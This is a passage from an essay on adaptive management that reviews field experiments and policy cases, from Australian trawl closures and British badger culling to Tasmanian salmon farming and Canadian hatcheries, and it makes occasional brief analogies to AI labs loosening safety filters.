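An immediate switch to trapping is the fairer comparison for the trials, because it also beat the existing regime by a wide margin. Compared with that switch, a two-year trial gained only A$0.5 million, because survey catches vary so much that managers would often have picked the wrong model. A five-year trial gained A$5.2 million, half of the A$10.4 million that instant and perfect knowledge of the fish would have been worth. Sainsbury concluded that a trial should last about 5 to 15 years, because the extra knowledge from a longer one would often cost more than it was worth.

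The third row of the table shows the passive option, which was to run surveys while trawling continued. Five years of this would have been worth almost no more than switching at once, and ten years would have been worth less. The sponges had little chance to grow back under trawling, so managers would have had little opportunity to recognise the habitat explanation even if it was true. They also would not have learned whether a trap fishery could grow.

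### Three zones

State officials liked the proposal, but federal officials initially thought the existing arrangement was acceptable. In October 1985 the two governments agreed to close part of the shelf to foreign trawlers, and in October 1987 they closed a second part. That left three zones to compare: one closed in 1985, one closed in 1987 and one still open. CSIRO, the national research agency where Sainsbury worked, surveyed the fish and the seabed every year.

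Because the closures were staggered, the researchers could make two comparisons. Until 1987 they could compare the first closed zone with two that were still trawled, and afterwards they could see whether the second zone began to change as the first had. A warm year or a good breeding season would probably have affected all three zones.

The trial did not go entirely as planned. Sainsbury acknowledges that the governments never formally adopted adaptive management as their policy and that they closed the zones partly for other reasons. In 1988 Australian trawlers, which nobody had included in the 1985 analysis, began working in the closed areas. Managers restricted them to the eastern part so that some of the seabed stayed free of trawling.

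When Sainsbury and colleagues analysed the whole experiment in 1997, they found that emperors and snappers had increased in the areas closed to trawling and declined where trawling continued. Sponges and other seabed life had also begun to recover in the closed areas. In *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities*, Keesing, Althaus and colleagues (2021) regard the 1997 analysis as confirming one of the experiment's hypotheses, that the state of the seabed helps determine which fish live there.

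More fish in a closed zone would have been weak evidence by itself, because emperors would recover somewhat under the other explanations too once trawlers stopped catching them. But the seabed recovered at the same time, which made the habitat explanation more likely. Still, there were only three zones, and the managers had not chosen them at random. The researchers also couldn't tell in 1997 how far the recovery would go. Sainsbury's models had assumed that a sponge needs 6 to 10 years to reach 25 centimetres, longer than the experiment had run.

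The probe was cheap compared with what it could reveal. Sainsbury budgeted A$0.3 million a year for surveys. Even closing the entire shelf would have cost only the A$0.5 million in access fees, and the Taiwanese fleet had other places to fish. He also noted that the fish were fairly short-lived, so they would respond within a few years, and that the authorities could control who fished where. He thought that in many fisheries, closures this large would be neither feasible nor justifiable.

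Probing helped when managers gave up little by doing it. That condition is the hardest to meet with an AI safeguard, because a lab that loosens a filter may give up much more.

Australia did change how it managed the shelf. According to FRDC, the government-backed body that helped fund the later research, Australia excluded foreign fleets in 1990 and imposed tight controls on trawling and trapping in the early 1990s. Keesing and colleagues add that in the late 1990s managers divided the new Australian trawl fishery into zones much like those in the experiment. The experiment was not the only reason for these changes, since supporting Australian fishers was already government policy in 1985.

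### The return in 2017

In October and November 2017, a CSIRO team on the research ship *Investigator* returned to the shelf and sampled 100 sites. They used the same type of net as in the 1990s surveys, again with a camera mounted on it. Keesing and colleagues chose sites with different combinations of past and recent trawling. They also took account of natural differences between the sites, such as depth, that could be mistaken for an effect of fishing.

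The seabed had largely recovered by 2017. Sponges were about as dense that year as they had been at neighbouring sites in 1963, and denser than in 1995–97. In the earlier surveys, seabed life was generally sparser where the Taiwanese fleet had trawled most, but by 2017 that pattern had disappeared. Simulations of the whole history of trawling suggested that the fleet had reduced seabed life across the region by 5–35%, depending on the type of organism and the assumptions, and that seabed life had since returned to within a few per cent of its original level.

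Fish had increased in most areas too. Less fishing alone could explain much of this, but species that live among sponges and corals featured prominently in the increase, as the habitat explanation predicts.

In individual zones, less trawling did not always go with more fish. In Area 1, the core of the Australian trawl fishery, fish increased significantly although trawling remained relatively heavy. In Area 3, where managers had banned trawling in 1998, fish did not increase significantly. West of the fishery, largely inside a marine park closed to trawling since 1993, nearly every group of fish declined, and Keesing and colleagues could not explain why.

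They suspect that the zones differed from the start. Trawlers had always favoured certain grounds in Area 1, probably because parts of the seabed there were hard enough to support many sponges and the fish that live among them. Area 3 may never have had many of these sponges or fish, so a ban there would have had little to restore. Area 3 may also have been easier to close because fishers valued it less. However, a separate underwater video survey in 2010 found more of some valuable species in Area 3 than in other zones, which complicates this explanation.

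Sainsbury's calculation had assumed that the two halves of the shelf would behave the same way. If managers had compared only Area 1 with Area 3 in 2017, they might have concluded that trawling did no harm. The researchers could avoid this mistake because decades of surveys let them compare each area with its own past.

### Stocking and habitat in German lakes

Experiments in Germany came much closer to the ideal of many separate units. Angling clubs there manage many small lakes and commonly try to improve the fishing by stocking them with fish bred or caught elsewhere.

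*Ecosystem-based management outperforms species-focused stocking for enhancing fish populations* (Radinger, Matern and colleagues, 2023) reports a six-year study in which researchers worked with clubs on 20 lakes and sampled more than 150,000 fish. They added fish to some lakes. In others, they sank bundles of dead wood to improve the habitat, and in some of these they also dug out shallow areas along the shore, where plants can grow and young fish can hide. They left other lakes unchanged for comparison.

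The researchers sampled the lakes before and after these changes and compared the trend in each treated group with that in the untouched lakes. As a hypothetical example, if catches rose from 100 to 130 fish per sample in both the stocked and the untouched lakes, the estimated effect of stocking would be zero, even though every club that stocked its lake would have seen catches rise.

Stocking did not increase fish numbers. Adding dead wood made no difference on average. Adding shallow areas consistently increased the number of fish, especially young ones. If the team had added both wood and shallows to one lake, it would have seen more fish and might well have recommended wood to everybody.

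This was possible because there were many similar lakes with little movement of fish between them, and local clubs had the authority to change how they managed their own water. The risks were small. A failed treatment wasted a club's money and effort, and the anglers who bore the loss belonged to clubs that had agreed to take part. Digging shallow areas is expensive, but the clubs that stocked their lakes were only doing what many clubs already paid to do. The probe therefore also tested this common practice, which turned out to be useless.

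Angling clubs don't always give up a practice when researchers publish evidence against it. *Participatory adaptive management leads to environmental learning outcomes extending beyond the sphere of science* (Fujitani, McFall and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of whether taking part in an experiment would change anglers' minds. In a separate set of trials, club members helped to vary the stocking of two species in 24 lakes. Other anglers heard a standard lecture, and a control group did neither. Eight months later, the participants remembered more ecology than the lecture group, and they were the only group that had become less inclined to stock fish in future. The study measured what anglers intended to do, which may differ from what they did, but it suggests that who carries out a probe can affect whether anyone acts on the result.

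### Wolves, pens and mountain caribou

Mountain caribou in western Canada were a more urgent problem because some herds were close to disappearing. Logging and other industry had replaced old forest with young growth that feeds moose and deer. More moose and deer support more wolves, which also kill caribou. Restoring old forest takes many decades, longer than the smallest herds were likely to last.

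Governments and First Nations therefore tried several emergency measures. They shot wolves, encouraged hunters to reduce moose numbers, and moved caribou from one herd to another. They also built maternal pens, where pregnant females give birth and stay with their calves for the first few weeks, fenced off from predators. *Saving endangered species using adaptive management* (Serrouya, Seip and colleagues, 2019) compared treated and untreated herds across more than 90,000 square kilometres.

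Herds grew fastest where managers combined measures that helped caribou at different stages of life. A pen protects newborn calves but does little for adults after they leave it, while removing wolves can help both. The benefit did not depend on how badly industry had damaged the surrounding forest, so the measures appeared to work even in poor habitat.

Harding, Bourbonnais and colleagues (2020) challenged this in *No statistical support for wolf control and maternal penning as conservation measures for endangered mountain caribou*. The herds belonged to different ecotypes (populations adapted to different terrain and snow conditions) that had been faring differently. When Harding and colleagues allowed for ecotype in their reanalysis, they found no statistical support for either measure.

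The dispute was possible because nobody had chosen the treated herds by lottery. A lottery that put some herds of each ecotype in each comparison group would have made the dispute easier to settle, although there were few herds and some were too small to wait for treatment.

Later evidence favours wolf control. *Effectiveness of population-based recovery actions for threatened southern mountain caribou* (Lamb, Williams and colleagues, 2024) analysed 51 years of records from 40 herds. Wolf reduction was the only measure that consistently increased herd growth when managers used it alone. Combining it with maternal pens or extra food produced rapid growth, but managers had tried those combinations on only four herds. The long records help answer the objection about ecotypes, since a herd's ecotype doesn't change when wolf control begins. They don't rule out every other explanation, because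 managers chose when and where to act.

Lamb and colleagues estimated that by 2023 there were 52% more caribou than there would have been without any of the measures. The total had still fallen by 51% since 1991, and more than a third of the herds had effectively died out. One of the clearest recoveries was in the Klinse-Za herd in British Columbia, where two First Nations led a programme that combined a maternal pen with wolf reduction. The herd grew from 38 animals in 2013 to 101 in 2021. This is strong evidence that combining the two can rescue a herd, but it doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the pen.

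Managers could learn from this probe because the herds lived far enough apart to be treated differently and because the treatments were strong. But the strong treatments also killed hundreds of wolves, and culling one animal to protect another can backfire, as it did in a British trial with badgers. The untreated herds gave researchers the comparison they needed but remained exposed to wolves, and any herd that disappeared during the experiment could not benefit from the result.

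## Where did probing do harm?

The British trial that backfired concerned bovine tuberculosis (TB), which cattle and badgers pass to one another. When tests find TB in a herd, an event officials call a breakdown, the authorities slaughter the infected animals and restrict the farm's trade. Between 1975 and 1997 the government killed more than 20,000 badgers to protect cattle, but TB in cattle kept rising. Officials had never chosen at random where to cull, so they couldn't tell whether the culls had slowed the rise, done nothing or made it worse.

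### Local and widespread culling

In 1998 the government launched the Randomised Badger Culling Trial to find out. *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling* (Jenkins, Woodroffe and Donnelly, 2010) describes the design. Researchers chose 30 areas of about 100 square kilometres each, in parts of England with a lot of TB, and grouped them into ten sets of three. They surveyed the badgers in every area, then randomly assigned a different treatment to each area in a set.

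- Widespread culling: staff trapped and shot badgers across all the land they could get access to, and repeated the cull about once a year.
- Local culling: staff killed badgers only in response to a breakdown, around the affected farms.
- No culling: staff left the badgers alone.

In November 2003 the government suspended local culling, after the scientists overseeing the trial estimated that breakdowns were 27% more common in the local-culling areas than in the areas without culling.

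Their explanation was that culling some badgers makes the survivors roam further. Badgers live in groups that keep to their own territories, which limits contact between groups. A cull that removes some of the animals disrupts these territories, and the survivors meet more badgers and more cattle. A cull can therefore spread the infection while reducing the number of animals that carry it.

The results for widespread culling fitted this explanation. In *Positive and negative effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle*, Donnelly, Woodroffe and colleagues (2006) estimated that breakdowns fell by 19% inside the culled areas but rose by 29% on land up to two kilometres outside them. With more years of data, Jenkins and colleagues estimated a 23% fall inside and a 25% rise outside during the culling period, although the margin of error for the rise just included no change.

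Because of this spillover, the size of a cull matters. If a cull covers a circle of 150 square kilometres, the two-kilometre ring around it covers 99, so the benefit inside can outweigh the harm outside. If it covers only 17 square kilometres, the ring is about two and a half times as large as the circle. Jenkins and colleagues calculated that a cull of this size causes as many breakdowns in the ring as it prevents. The ring may therefore make up nearly all of the area affected by a local cull around a few farms.

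The effects also changed with time. Between the first and second culls, breakdowns inside the culled areas were only 4% lower than in the areas without culling, while those outside were 43% higher. After the fourth cull, breakdowns were 32% lower inside and 15% higher outside. The benefit inside persisted after culling ended but disappeared within about three years.

Jenkins and colleagues calculated what this would mean for a 150-square-kilometre cull. Over five years it would prevent about 17 breakdowns inside the area and cause about 12 around it. Including later benefits, it would prevent about 23 in total, of the 187 that would otherwise have occurred. That would save about £610,000, but five years of trapping would cost £2.14 million.

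### Did the trial cause the harm or reveal it?

Culling harmed some farmers. Jenkins and colleagues put the cost of each breakdown at £27,000, so the 12 extra breakdowns around a single large cull would cost farmers and taxpayers about £330,000. These breakdowns would occur outside the culled area, on farms the cull was not meant to protect. The same problem could arise if AI customers had different filters and attackers moved between them.

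Whether the trial made matters worse depends on what the government would have done without it. Officials had long responded to outbreaks by killing badgers nearby, so the local-culling arm resembled existing practice. If local culls raised TB in the trial, similar culls may have been raising it for years before. An official who saw TB rise after a cull could easily have concluded that the cull had been too small. The trial probably prevented harm compared with continuing that policy, because it limited local culling to ten areas and then ended it there too.

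The comparison is less favourable for widespread culling, which was more drastic than most earlier measures. Farmers just outside the culled areas would probably have been better off, at least for the first few years, without that arm of the trial. Everyone else benefited when the government decided against a national cull in 2008, partly because of the trial's results.

Stopping the local-culling arm early also made its result less certain. Trials that stop early because of a striking interim result tend to overstate the effect, since a run of bad luck makes an early stop more likely. Widespread culling looked almost useless inside its own areas at first but improved later. Nobody knows whether local culling would have improved too, though the culls were so small that there is little reason to expect it.

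### What ten areas per arm can settle

The evidence on widespread culling seemed firmer because that arm of the trial ran to the end, but nearly two decades later, scientists still disagree about how strong it is. *Bovine TB strategy review update* (Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues, 2025), written by a panel of five academics advising the government, examined the dispute and reprinted the raw figures.

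People can reasonably disagree about what those figures show. The culled areas had 404 breakdowns among 1,201 herds (34 per 100), and the areas without culling had 478 among 1,268 (38 per 100). The culled area did better than its partner in six of the ten pairs and worse in four. In one pair the culled area had 11 breakdowns per 100 herds and its partner had 32, while in another the culled area had 49 and its partner had 21.

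Some of these gaps existed before the trial. In the pair where the culled area did so badly, its rate had already been about twice its partner's over the previous three years. A lottery balances such differences on average, but with only ten pairs it can leave large ones. After adjusting for each area's earlier rate, the culled area did better than its partner in seven of the ten pairs. A fair coin gives at least seven heads in ten tosses about one time in six.

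Counting pairs ignores how large each difference was, so researchers fit statistical models instead. The model that Donnelly and colleagues used can be written as:

expected breakdowns = set effect × culling effect × (herds)^a × (past breakdowns)^b

The set effect allows for differences between the ten sets of areas, and the exponents a and b describe how strongly breakdowns depend on the number of herds and on past breakdowns. Donnelly and colleagues estimated both exponents from the data, so they had to estimate 13 quantities in all from the totals for 20 areas.

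In 2024 Paul Torgerson and colleagues objected to the estimate of 0.05 for a. Taken literally, it means that an area with twice as many herds would have only 3.5% more breakdowns. They considered this biologically implausible and set a to 1, so that doubling the herds would double the breakdowns. The estimated benefit of culling then shrank to 13.5%, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. Part of the answer is that past breakdowns already reflect the number of herds, so a low value of a is less strange than it looks.

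Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly replied in two papers the same year. They tried a wider range of models and stood by the original conclusion. Torgerson and colleagues rejected that defence in 2025.

Later that year the Godfray panel took a position between them. It agreed with Torgerson and colleagues that the rate of breakdowns was the natural thing to study, but thought they had used the wrong model. The panel modelled the odds that a herd would have a breakdown, and estimated a fall of about 17%.

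| Analysis | How it treats herd numbers | Estimated fall | Evidence that culling had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donnelly and colleagues | Estimates their influence from the data | 19% (6% to 29%) | Strong |
| Torgerson and colleagues | Assumes breakdowns rise in proportion to herds | 13.5% | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Godfray and colleagues | Models the odds that a herd has a breakdown | 17% (3% to 30%) | Just passes the usual 5% test |

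The three estimates are close together. The disagreement is mostly about how sure we can be that the effect isn't zero, which depends on choices that the data can hardly settle. The panel compared versions of its model using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. The version with a culling effect scored 0.3 points better than the version without one, but statisticians usually regard a gap of less than 2 as negligible.

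Another choice was whether to treat herds as independent. If they are independent, the trial has nearly 2,500 observations, and the panel's model gives a result that chance alone would produce about one time in 1,000. But herds in the same area can infect one another, so one local outbreak may show up as several breakdowns. When the panel allowed for this, the figure rose to about one in 24. An AI lab would face the same problem if it treated thousands of users in a few dozen organisations as independent.

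The 27% rise under local culling was estimated from the same number of areas over fewer years, so it deserves at least as much caution. The estimate is imprecise, but it was a good enough reason to stop because continuing might have harmed more farms.

Even so, the trial isolated the effect of culling better than the much larger programme that followed. Farming groups began their own culls in 2013 and have killed more than 240,000 badgers. Godfray and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 cull areas, where confirmed breakdowns fell by 56%. But the authorities had also introduced other measures, including a more sensitive cattle test, and the panel concluded that nobody can statistically separate their effects from that of culling. It thought culling had probably helped, partly because genetic sequencing of the bacteria supports the view that badgers infect cattle.

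### A salmon expansion with a promise to adjust

The authorities had no trial results to consult when they allowed a large expansion of salmon farming in Macquarie Harbour, on the west coast of Tasmania. They relied on monitoring to detect whether the expansion was too large.

Salmon farming began there in the 1980s. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Huon Aquaculture Group Limited v Minister for the Environment* (2018), the three companies in the harbour, Huon, Petuna and Tassal, proposed in 2012 to increase the area they could lease from 564 to 926 hectares and the number of young fish they put into the water each year from about 3.2 million to 6.3 million.

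The harbour borders a World Heritage area and is home to almost all the world's Maugean skates, endangered relatives of the stingray. The federal government therefore had to decide whether the expansion needed a full environmental assessment. Tasmania's government, which supported the plan, told the federal minister that an "adaptive management framework" would deal with everything the farms added to the water.

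Under this framework, a computer model estimated how many fish the harbour could support. The companies and the state would monitor the water and the seabed, use the readings to check the model, and adjust the number of fish accordingly. State rules let officials cap the density and total weight of the fish. On October 3, 2012, the minister ruled that the expansion could go ahead without a full assessment, provided the companies followed specified conditions.

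On the North West Shelf, managers closed some zones and left others open to compare them. In Macquarie Harbour, adaptive management was instead a reason to allow an expansion the companies wanted for commercial reasons. The farms shared one body of water, so no part of it could serve as an untouched comparison. The framework depended on officials noticing damage, working out its cause and then acting, after the companies had invested in the expansion.

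### Oxygen and skates

The harbour's deep water is naturally low in oxygen. As EPA Tasmania's *Macquarie Harbour Dissolved Oxygen* explains, a shallow sill at the mouth restricts the flow of seawater, and fresh river water forms a layer on top. The deep water gets most of its new oxygen when the weather allows seawater to spill over the sill. Between these events, decaying organic matter gradually depletes the oxygen. Fish farms add more organic matter in the form of faeces and uneaten feed.

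EPA Tasmania, the state's environmental regulator, has records from the centre of the harbour going back to 1993. Historically, oxygen rarely fell below 40% of what the water could hold. Between 2013 and 2020 it fell below 20% several times.

Evidence about the skates came much later. The *2014-2024 Macquarie Harbour Maugean skate population status and monitoring report* (Moreno, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) compared net surveys from years when the methods were similar. It used 2014 as the baseline because no earlier one exists, although the expansion had already received approval by then. The next comparable survey was in 2021.

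| Year | Skates caught per metre of net per hour | Change from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.17 | |
| 2021 | 0.06 | −64% |
| 2022 | 0.04 | −77% |
| 2023 | 0.11 | −35% |
| 2024 | 0.21 | +23% |

Researchers studied the skates between 2014 and 2021, but mostly for purposes other than measuring the population, such as tracking individual animals. Their catches could not show whether the population was changing. During the years when oxygen was lowest, no reliable measure could have triggered a rule to cut salmon numbers when skates declined.

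The catch rate is also an imperfect measure of skate numbers, because it rises if the animals move to places where nets catch them more easily. Moreno and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the recent variation. They also tagged 214 skates, recaptured four, and estimated a population of about 4,100, with an uncertainty range of 1,600 to 15,000.

### Eleven years to change the conditions

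Huon had helped to plan the expansion and had enlarged its own farms, but it came to believe that the expansion had damaged the harbour and reduced its oxygen. It went to court to have the 2012 ruling declared invalid, arguing, among other things, that the ruling was too uncertain because it depended on decisions a state official would make from time to time. That flexibility made the framework adaptive. Petuna and Tassal replied that they had relied on the ruling and would lose money if the court overturned it.

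The court dismissed Huon's case in July 2018. It did not decide whether the farms had harmed the skate, because Huon had dropped that claim before the trial.

The federal government was also slow to reconsider. According to a brief from Australia's environment department, *Notification of Proposed Decision* (DCCEEW, 2026), someone asked the minister in November 2016 to review the 2012 ruling. Eighteen months later an official refused, on the grounds that the expansion was complete because the companies had already built the farms and begun operating them. Seven weeks after that, the judge in Huon's case found that the expansion included the continuing operation of the farms, which undercut the reason for the refusal.

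In the meantime, from 2017, the regulator reduced the weight of fish it allowed in the harbour, and oxygen began to recover in 2020. But EPA Tasmania's *Macquarie Harbour* shows that the regulator added three conditions on dissolved oxygen only in November 2023, when it renewed the farms' licences. One condition required plans to offset the farms' effect on oxygen. By then, Moreno and Semmens's *Interim report* (2023) had drawn attention to the skate's decline, and environmental groups had again asked the minister to reopen the 2012 ruling.

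In January 2025 the department advised the minister to begin the process of revoking that ruling. It concluded that the expansion had had a significant impact on the skate and was likely to keep having one, but reported in the same brief that the companies were complying with the conditions the minister had set in 2012.

### Disagreement over the cause

The Tasmanian Government disputed the department's conclusion, saying in its submission to the federal review that there was no evidence of a current, direct causal link between salmon farming and the skate's decline. It argued in an addendum (Tasmanian Government, 2024) that oxygen had returned to its historical range and young skates had appeared while farming continued. Salmon companies also argued that the survey results gave the minister no grounds for closing the farms, according to Fish Farming Expert's *Science shows salmon pens aren't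 a threat to skate, claim fish farmers*.

Campaigners interpreted the same surveys differently. The Australian Marine Conservation Society's *Slight uptick in Maugean skate estimates won't save them from extinction* (2025) emphasised the uncertainty in the higher catches and a correlation between more intensive farming and fewer skates. WWF-Australia's *Review of Ecostandards for salmon farming in MH* (2021) had found that people disagreed about how much of the change in the harbour was due to farming, river dams or natural processes.

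The timing doesn't point to a single cause. Moreno and colleagues estimated when the skates they caught had hatched, and found a sharp drop in surviving young from 2010, two years before the expansion. Oxygen was already falling then. In 2019 two extreme environmental events hit the harbour, and about 44% of the skates researchers were tracking appear to have died. The expansion can't explain the first drop, but low oxygen may have left the skates less able to survive the events of 2019.

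The location of the decline is also consistent with harm from farming. Between 2014 and 2022 the catch fell significantly at two of the three survey sites, but not at the third, which is in the World Heritage area, outside the farming zones. But the sites differ in depth and in distance from the sea and the main river, and nobody chose them to test the effect of the farms.

The later recovery shows that skate numbers can rise while some farming continues. It doesn't show that the earlier expansion was harmless, because by then the farms held fewer fish and the oxygen had improved. Farming very probably contributed to the loss of oxygen, since decaying waste consumes it. How much of the skate's decline this caused is unknown, and may remain so because there is no early baseline or comparison site.

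### The position in 2026

The minister did not revoke the 2012 ruling. In March 2025 the Australian parliament restricted the power to reopen old decisions of this kind, and The Guardian reported that the government later confirmed salmon farming could continue in the harbour. A community group has challenged that decision. According to Equity Generation Lawyers' *NWTAS for Clean Oceans Inc v Minister for Environment and Water*, the Federal Court allowed the three salmon companies to join the case in March 2026. In February the government had declined to move the skate from endangered to critically endangered, which conservationists quoted in Tasmanian Times (2026) condemned.

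The University of Tasmania's *Hope for Maugean skate as juveniles reach adulthood in Macquarie Harbour* reports that many of the adult skate caught in 2025 had hatched in 2020 and 2021, so some of the young from those years had survived to breed. The researchers warn that the species will probably need several good years in a row for a lasting recovery.

EPA Tasmania found that oxygen levels below about 15 metres began to fall again in the second half of 2025, during the wettest spring and summer since 1998. It thinks heavy river flow weakened the inflow of seawater. Levels in the shallower water that skates prefer stayed fairly stable. In July 2026 the regulator ordered the companies to add as much oxygen as their farms consume, an average of 10.3 tonnes a day.

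### Why it was easier to stop the cull

The badger trial took almost five years from the first culls to suspend local culling. By then the scientists had ten areas without culling to compare with the others, and cattle testing gave them a steady count of breakdowns. They could recommend action without first working out how the harm came about. Stopping was also simple, because staff only had to leave the badgers alone and no business depended on the cull.

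The regulators in Macquarie Harbour could always blame a bad year on the weather, the dams or the mines upstream, and without a comparison they couldn't easily rule out those causes. Acting also became harder as the farms grew. The department expected revoking the 2012 ruling to stop farming in the harbour in practice, and the state premier, local mayors and the companies wrote to the prime minister about the case. In 2012 the government could have refused the expansion, or approved a smaller one and surveyed the skates first, without closing any farms.

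A lab takes a similar risk when it loosens a filter for every customer and promises to tighten it if misuse rises, because customers will build products that depend on the looser setting.

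## Why were most planned experiments never run?

The badger trial and the North West Shelf closures are unusual because they were actually run. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most of the experiments never began, and the handful that did had serious problems with monitoring.

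Walters traces most of the failures to three causes. Agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring, decision makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and nobody was willing to do the hard work of leading a complicated new programme.

### Counting the attempts

*Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) reports on 25 planning exercises that Walters took part in over two decades. Seven led to fairly large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners couldn't find a practical experiment. The rest either vanished or stalled while planners kept refining computer models.

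The most thorough later count is by Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*. They found 1,336 articles on the subject, of which 61 claimed to describe it in use. Those articles covered 54 projects, and 27 of the projects came with numerical results. Only 13 also compared the results with an explicit model of the system. (The paper's abstract instead describes these 13 as the projects with published monitoring data, which fits the other counts less well.)

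Westgate and colleagues then checked the 13 projects against six criteria that follow the usual cycle of adaptive management, from setting goals with the people affected to adjusting the policy after monitoring. Four met all six, including the management of waterfowl hunting in the United States, which had run for 25 years.

Many of the 1,336 articles only discuss or recommend the approach, so these figures don't mean that 95% of attempts failed. The search would also have missed experiments that went by another name or appeared only in agency reports. Walters's 25 cases are a better guide to the failure rate because they were all real attempts, though they all come from one man.

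It is also unclear how much the successful projects gained. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) asked whether the method works and answered, "We do not know yet." *Adaptive management: where are we now?* (Rist, Campbell and Frost, 2012) examined 187 papers from 2009. More than half advocated adaptive management, but only 15 reported using it. Nine of the 15 reported success, and none compared the outcome with what another approach would have achieved.

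### What stopped them

Monitoring is expensive because an experiment needs several treated and untreated places, and managers usually want to follow many species in each. The benefits also come late. According to Walters, populations of fish, birds and mammals usually take at least a decade or two to respond fully, so an agency that discounts future benefits by 3% a year or more will rarely find an experiment worthwhile.

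A legal duty to evaluate a policy doesn't guarantee money for the monitoring. California's Marine Life Protection Act required an adaptive approach to evaluating the state's marine reserves, and many people took part in choosing the sites. But Walters notes in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that there was little interest in the monitoring needed to find out which reserves were working.

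Walters's 1997 review also argues that opponents often count the cost of an experiment but not the cost of carrying on without one. On the Hudson River, nuclear power plants were killing fish larvae, and environmental groups wanted cooling towers that could cost as much as $1 billion. For several million dollars a year, the operators could instead have synchronised their refuelling shutdowns, so that researchers could compare years of heavy and light larval losses. If there was even a 10% chance that a court or legislature would order the towers, the expected cost of carrying on as before was about $100 million. This comparison slightly favours the experiment, because it leaves out the chance that the results might have shown the towers were necessary.

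Officials had their own reasons to avoid experiments. Agency staff often told Walters that they had to sound certain to keep their credibility with politicians. Teams that estimated fish stocks routinely reported more confidence than their data justified, because they expected the fishing industry to seize on the most optimistic figure in any wide range.

Delay can also be rational for an individual official. An experiment brings immediate protests and may end in embarrassment, while a short delay may leave the decision to somebody else. Some problems also go away on their own. Lee adds that an experiment shows critics what the managers are doing and whether it works. It may soon reveal something awkward, while the benefits of learning are uncertain and distant.

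Building a better model is a respectable way to delay an experiment. In seven of Walters's cases, agencies built a first planning model, then invested heavily in data collection and detailed simulation, and ran no experiment. He argues that this extra work can't settle the question, because several models often fit the same history but make very different predictions, as Sainsbury's four explanations did.

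The experiments that went ahead mostly had one lead agency and a few dedicated people. The approach struggled where several agencies shared authority, as in the Florida Everglades and on the Columbia River. Dam operators on the Columbia released extra water each spring to carry young salmon to the sea faster, which cost more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Walters thought they would have spent less and learned more by alternating high and ordinary flows in a planned sequence. Because hatcheries, habitat and ocean conditions were changing at the same time as the flows, nobody could isolate the effect of the extra water.

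### Canada's salmon hatcheries

Canada's Salmonid Enhancement Program had the money and leadership that other projects lacked. It aimed to double the catch of Pacific salmon. Walters and Holling describe it as a $300 million programme that its promoters presented as experimental. Staff were to spend a ten-year first phase running pilot studies of methods ranging from habitat improvement to hatcheries, then expand whatever had worked best in a second phase.

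*Salmon Enhancement*, an official review by Pearse (1994), gives a different impression of the government's attitude. In 1978, a year after the minister announced the programme, a public discussion paper described the technology as "now proved and ready for full-scale application". Most of the first-phase investment went into large hatcheries, for engineering and economic reasons.

The hatcheries did tag young fish with coded wire so that biologists could estimate how many survived at sea. Survival was good at first, but then it dropped sharply at several hatcheries, especially for chinook salmon, and stayed low.

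The government planned to assess the first phase before going further. Pearse reports that an internal evaluation in 1985 found too little data on returning adults to judge performance, but the second phase was approved in 1987 anyway. By 1993 the programme had spent $526 million, and Pearse estimated that the lifetime costs of its facilities would exceed the benefits by $592 million. Better fishing management had meanwhile raised the catch of wild salmon by more than the hatcheries and other facilities added. *Upstream*, a book on salmon in the Pacific Northwest, concludes that the programme failed to collect the data needed to evaluate its benefits and risks. Tagging could measure how many hatchery fish survived, but not how they affected wild stocks.

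### A defence that nobody could refute

The programme's biologists blamed the ocean, arguing that warm water in the North Pacific since the late 1970s had harmed all young salmon. But the survival of wild salmon, which swam in the same water, had not fallen consistently.

Defenders of the hatcheries then argued that hatchery fish might be more sensitive to warm water than wild fish, perhaps because they carried more of some disease that heat makes worse. Walters and Holling call this a time-treatment interaction, meaning a treatment's result depends on the conditions when managers apply it.

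The wild fish were no longer a useful comparison, since they would be expected to do better under the new argument. Laboratory work couldn't settle the matter either, because if researchers ruled out one disease, defenders could suggest another.

The difficulty can be written as a simple equation. Suppose that survival at a hatchery that opened in year s, measured in a later year t, is

survival = A(t − s) + B(t)

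Here A is the effect of the hatchery's age, which might be harmful if, for example, its stock deteriorates genetically. B is the effect of that year's ocean on hatchery fish. If every hatchery opens in 1972, all the hatcheries are five years old in 1977, and a fall in survival that year could come from A, B, or both. Building fifty more hatcheries in 1972 would make the estimate of the fall more precise but wouldn't show its cause.

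The remedy is to open hatcheries in different years, which Walters and Holling call a staircase design. In an invented example, one hypothesis is that survival falls after five years of operation, and the other is that it falls because the ocean turned warm in 1977 and stayed warm.

| Hatcheries opened in | If age is the cause | If warm water is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Survival falls in 1977 | Survival falls in 1977 |
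| 1977 | Survival falls in 1982 | Survival is low from the start |
| 1982 | Survival falls in 1987 | Survival is low from the start |

With only the first group of hatcheries, the two hypotheses predict the same result. Later groups let researchers tell them apart by comparing old and new hatcheries in the same year. Both groups face the same ocean, so its effect cancels out and the remaining difference reflects the hatcheries' age. This works only if the groups are otherwise alike. If managers built at the best sites first, later hatcheries might do worse for that reason, so managers should set the building order by lottery.

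Walters and Holling estimated that such a test would have taken about 25 years, but the programme had allowed only ten. It would also have needed many more hatcheries than most field studies could afford.

A few of the programme's hatcheries opened later, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and appeared to go through the same drop from high to low survival. This counts against the warm-water defence, under which survival should have been poor from the start. The evidence is weak, though, because there were few of these hatcheries and competition for food at sea could also explain the drop. Annual releases of young salmon from hatcheries and other facilities roughly doubled between 1977 and 1990. Researchers suggested deliberately cutting releases to test this explanation, which Walters thought could cost between $10 million and $100 million a year in lost catches.

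Medical researchers use a related design called the stepped wedge, in which every group begins without the treatment and the groups switch to it one after another. *Staircase cluster randomised trial designs* (Kasza, Hooper and Forbes, 2019) recommends it for treatments that are irreversible or that everyone will eventually receive. An agency can therefore turn a policy it already intends to introduce everywhere into an experiment by staggering the starting dates.

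### Is the method impractical?

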